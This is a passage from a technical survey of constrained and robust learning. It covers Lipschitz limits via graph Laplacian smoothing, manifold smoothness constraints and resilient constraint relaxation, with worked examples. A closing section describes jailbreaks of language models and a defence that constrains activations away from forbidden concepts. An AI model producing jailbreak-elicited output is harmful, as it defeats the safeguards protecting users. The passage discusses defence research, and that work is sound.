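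*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) makes a broader case for probabilities, arguing that excluding every adversarial example is inherently strict and that worst-case robustness is probabilistic too, since nobody knows in advance whether a new input has adversarial examples. The second point is fair for accuracy figures, which average over inputs, but once the input is known, a Lipschitz certificate can prove that no perturbation within a certain radius changes its prediction. Work on probabilistic robustness continues with a benchmark, *PRBench* (2025), and another training paper, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026).

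### A Lipschitz limit on the learned function

Lipschitz constraints usually act on a network's weights. Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, put the limit on the function itself:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\nabla f(x)\|\le L\;\text{ for almost every }x.$$

They search over all Lipschitz functions instead of only those a particular network can represent. If the loss is strictly convex, the problem is convex and has a single solution.

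To compute it, they choose $n$ points $X_1,\dots,X_n$ as the vertices of a graph and look for an output $v_i$ at each one. Every labelled example contributes its loss to the nearest vertex. The Lipschitz limit becomes $\|v_i-v_j\|\le L\,\|X_i-X_j\|$ for each pair of linked vertices. With a multiplier $\lambda_{ij}$ for each link, the solution satisfies

$$g_i+\sum_j\lambda_{ij}(v_i-v_j)=0,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at vertex $i$ and $\lambda_{ij}$ also includes the weight of the link. The sum is a weighted graph Laplacian, which measures how far a vertex's output is from those of its neighbours. The multiplier is zero wherever the difference stays below the limit, so smoothing acts only where the function would otherwise be too steep.

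Suppose two vertices lie 0.5 apart, their labels are 0 and 1, the loss is the squared error and $L=1$. Without the limit, the outputs would be 0 and 1, a difference of 1 when only 0.5 is permitted. With the limit, the solution is $v_1=0.25$ and $v_2=0.75$. When $\lambda=1$, the loss gradient of 0.5 at the first vertex balances the smoothing term of $0.25-0.75=-0.5$.

Krishnan and colleagues update the outputs and multipliers in turn, a procedure that converges to the solution of the graph problem. On MNIST, they used 5,000 vertices, each linked to its five nearest neighbours. Accuracy, confidence and the change in confidence under a perturbation all rose with $L$, until the limit stopped having any effect at about $L=175$.

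They also reverse the problem and look for the smallest Lipschitz constant compatible with a given loss. In the two-vertex example, a total loss of at most 0.125 requires a slope of at least 1, and a loss of at most 0.02 requires a slope of at least 1.6. This bound depends only on the loss and the data distribution, so it holds for every architecture.

As with the rescaled linear classifier, though, a smaller slope doesn't always make decisions more robust. Raising $L$ from 1 to 2 in the example leaves the decision boundary halfway between the vertices. In a two-dimensional classification problem, Krishnan and colleagues gradually loosened the limit on the loss. Accuracy stayed at 93% as confidence fell, then dropped to 54% when the extra loss reached 0.25. Part of the trade-off they measure is therefore between smoothness and confidence, with no change in accuracy.

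The proof covers the ideal function, which the classifier in the experiments only approximates. The classifier gives each test image the output of the nearest vertex. In the two-vertex example, with the vertices at 0 and 0.5, the point 0.24 gets the output 0.25 and the point 0.26 gets 0.75, a slope of 25 where the limit is 1. If the limit holds for every pair of vertices, Kirszbraun's theorem guarantees that some function with the same Lipschitz constant passes through all their outputs, but the MNIST graph imposes the limit only on neighbours. Krishnan and colleagues leave the error of finite graphs, including the choice of interpolation, to future work.

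### Smoothness along the data

Images of a real object from different angles occupy only a thin part of the space of all pixel combinations. A common model of this is a manifold, a smooth curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Cerviño, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Globally Smooth Functions on Manifolds*, limit a function's slope only along such a surface $\mathcal M$:

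$$\min_{\theta,\,s}\;s\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le c,\qquad\|\nabla_{\mathcal M}f_\theta(z)\|^2\le s\;\text{ for almost every }z\in\mathcal M.$$

The first condition is a statistical constraint. The second applies at every point of the data, and $\sqrt s$ is the Lipschitz constant when distances are measured along the surface. Their example has two classes shaped like interlocking half-moons. Points on different moons can be close in a straight line, but the path between them along the data may be long or may not exist, so the function can change quickly in the gap between the moons.

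An older method, manifold regularization, penalizes the average squared slope over the data, which allows a few steep places. Cerviño and colleagues instead give each data point a multiplier. If three points have squared slopes of 1, 1 and 10, equal weights give an average of 4, while moving all the weight to the third point gives the maximum of 10. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate the slope at each data point by comparing its output with those of nearby points. This needs no labels.
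2. Update the network's weights to reduce the weighted average of the squared slopes plus $\mu$ times the prediction loss.
3. Raise the multipliers of the steepest points most, then rescale the set by projection so that its total stays fixed.
4. Raise $\mu$ if the prediction loss exceeds $c$, and lower it otherwise.

They tested the method on two prediction tasks. One was to predict how far a ground robot's motion would differ from a physical model, and the other was to predict the next state of a flying quadrotor. These are the errors:

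| Method | Robot on grass | Robot on pavement | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.42 | 0.0120 | 0.00666 |
| Smoothness penalty in the full space | 0.31 | 0.0065 | 0.00734 |
| Manifold regularization | 0.38 | 0.0045 | 0.00625 |
| Manifold Lipschitz constraint | 0.25 | 0.0032 | 0.00237 |

The constraint gave the lowest error each time. The quadrotor result comes from one training flight and one test flight of 12 seconds each. These experiments measure accuracy on new data, with no adversary.

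The theory resembles the general theorem for constrained learning, with the steepest slope as the objective. The proof assumes that two networks with similar outputs at a point also have similar gradients there. Cerviño and colleagues say this holds for networks with smooth activations such as $\tanh$. But $\tanh(x)$ and $\tanh(-x)$ are both zero at $x=0$, where their slopes are 1 and $-1$. The assumption therefore fails for any class that contains both functions, and the theorem as stated doesn't cover ordinary networks.

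### Comparison with bounded weights

Cerviño and colleagues criticize limits on the weights for requiring smoothness at inputs that never occur in ordinary data. This is a disadvantage for prediction on such data, but an adversary can choose inputs outside it. Suppose all data lie on the line $x_2=0$ and the function is $f(x)=x_1+100\,x_2$. Its slope along the data is 1, but the perturbation $(0,0.02)$ changes the output by 2. Limiting only the slope along the line during training does not limit the factor of 100.

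A cap on the weights also limits how much the output can change in this direction, because the resulting Lipschitz bound provably holds on and off the data. With a bound of 1, the same perturbation could change the output by at most 0.02. A slope estimated from neighbouring data points describes the function only near those points and can miss a steep section between two of them.

In their theory, Krishnan and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the data fill a convex region, so their limit applies to every input in that region. Real images are much sparser, and the graph constrains the outputs only at its vertices. A designer who wants both kinds of smoothness could train with a constraint along the data and certify the result with a bound computed from the weights, if training also keeps this bound small.

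### Relaxing a limit during training

A designer must often choose a limit before knowing what the network can achieve. If the network cannot meet the limit, the constrained problem has no solution, and an ordinary multiplier keeps growing. A limit that the network can barely meet can make the other loss very high. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, treat the limit as a starting point that training may loosen in exchange for a penalty.

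Let $P(u)$ be the best objective loss when the limit is $c+u$ instead of $c$. The designer chooses a cost $h(u)$ for loosening it by $u$, which starts at zero and rises at a growing rate. The rule is to loosen the limit until the next small step would cost as much as it gains:

$$h'(u)=-P'(u).$$

The right-hand side is the multiplier $\nu$ at the loosened limit. For the quadratic cost $h(u)=bu^2/2$, the rule becomes $u=\nu/b$, which *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) also derives.

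Suppose a designer minimizes the robust loss and wants a nominal loss of at most 0.2, but no network in the class gets below 0.3. For limits $c$ above 0.3, let the best robust loss be $1+0.01/(c-0.3)$. With $b=5$, the rule loosens the limit by 0.2, to 0.4, where the robust loss is 1.1. At that limit, the marginal penalty for loosening, $5\cdot0.2=1$, equals the marginal reduction in robust loss, $0.01/0.1^2=1$. The rule would loosen an easier limit of 1.0 by only 0.004. It therefore loosens hard requirements more than easy ones.

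Hounie and colleagues prove that a balance exists if $P$ is convex, and that it is unique if $h$ is strictly convex. They compute it by adding one update to the usual multiplier method. The slack $u$ grows while the multiplier exceeds the marginal cost $h'(u)$:

$$u\leftarrow\big[u-\eta_u\,(h'(u)-\nu)\big]_+.$$

The multiplier update then uses the loosened limit $c+u$ in place of $c$.

They stress that this differs from adding the requirements to the objective with fixed weights. It is still a penalty of another shape, because the best slack for any given network is exactly its excess over the limit. The problem is therefore the same as minimizing

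$$L_0(\theta)+h\big([L_1(\theta)-c]_+\big).$$

With a linear $h(u)=wu$, this is the penalty on the excess that selected model C in the earlier three-model example. A quadratic $h$ with $b=10$ also selects C, which has a total of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for A and 1.0 for B.

The designer still has to choose $b$, which sets how heavily a violation is penalized. The guarantee also changes, because the network is trained to meet the loosened limit. This is reasonable when the original limit was a guess. If the limit comes from a customer or a regulator, a network that misses it has failed, and it is more useful to learn that the limit is unreachable. Hounie and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers that should ignore transformations such as rotation, and to federated learning, in which several clients train a shared model on different data.

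Other papers relax limits on individual examples. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) uses a quadratic penalty when fine-tuning language models, and recovers the original limits as the penalty weight goes to infinity. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) caps the multipliers, which is equivalent to a linear penalty and tends to concentrate the violations on a few examples. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) trains a second network to produce the slack. If each image had its own limit on the robust loss, capping its multiplier would stop a mislabelled image from dominating training, but it would also allow the limits to stay violated on images that are merely difficult.

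### A robustness constraint on a language model

For a language model, the counterpart of an adversarial example is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model produce something it should refuse. *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs* (2025) describes a defence that imposes a constraint on the model's activations. For a jailbreak prompt $x$, it looks for the smallest change $\Delta\theta$ to a layer's weights that keeps the layer's output $o$ away from a list of forbidden concepts $c_1,\dots,c_n$:

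$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\;\|\Delta\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|o(x;\theta+\Delta\theta)-c_i\|_2\ge r\;\text{ for every }i.$$

For a purely linear layer and one concept, the solution is easy to work out. If the output is 0.2 from the concept, $r=0.5$ and the layer's input has norm 3, the output must move by 0.3, so the smallest weight change has norm $0.3/3=0.1$. The full method has a partly closed-form solution. The paper reports that the method outperformed state-of-the-art defences and the other two strategies tested, and that its main drawback is that it needs a list of forbidden concepts.

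This is a constraint on the output at particular prompts, enforced by changing the weights. It does not limit the expected loss over the prompts that attackers might write, so satisfying it on known jailbreaks does not show that the model will resist a new one. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) is closer to a statistical constraint because it fine-tunes language models under a probability limit, but that limit concerns harmful output rather than sensitivity to altered prompts.
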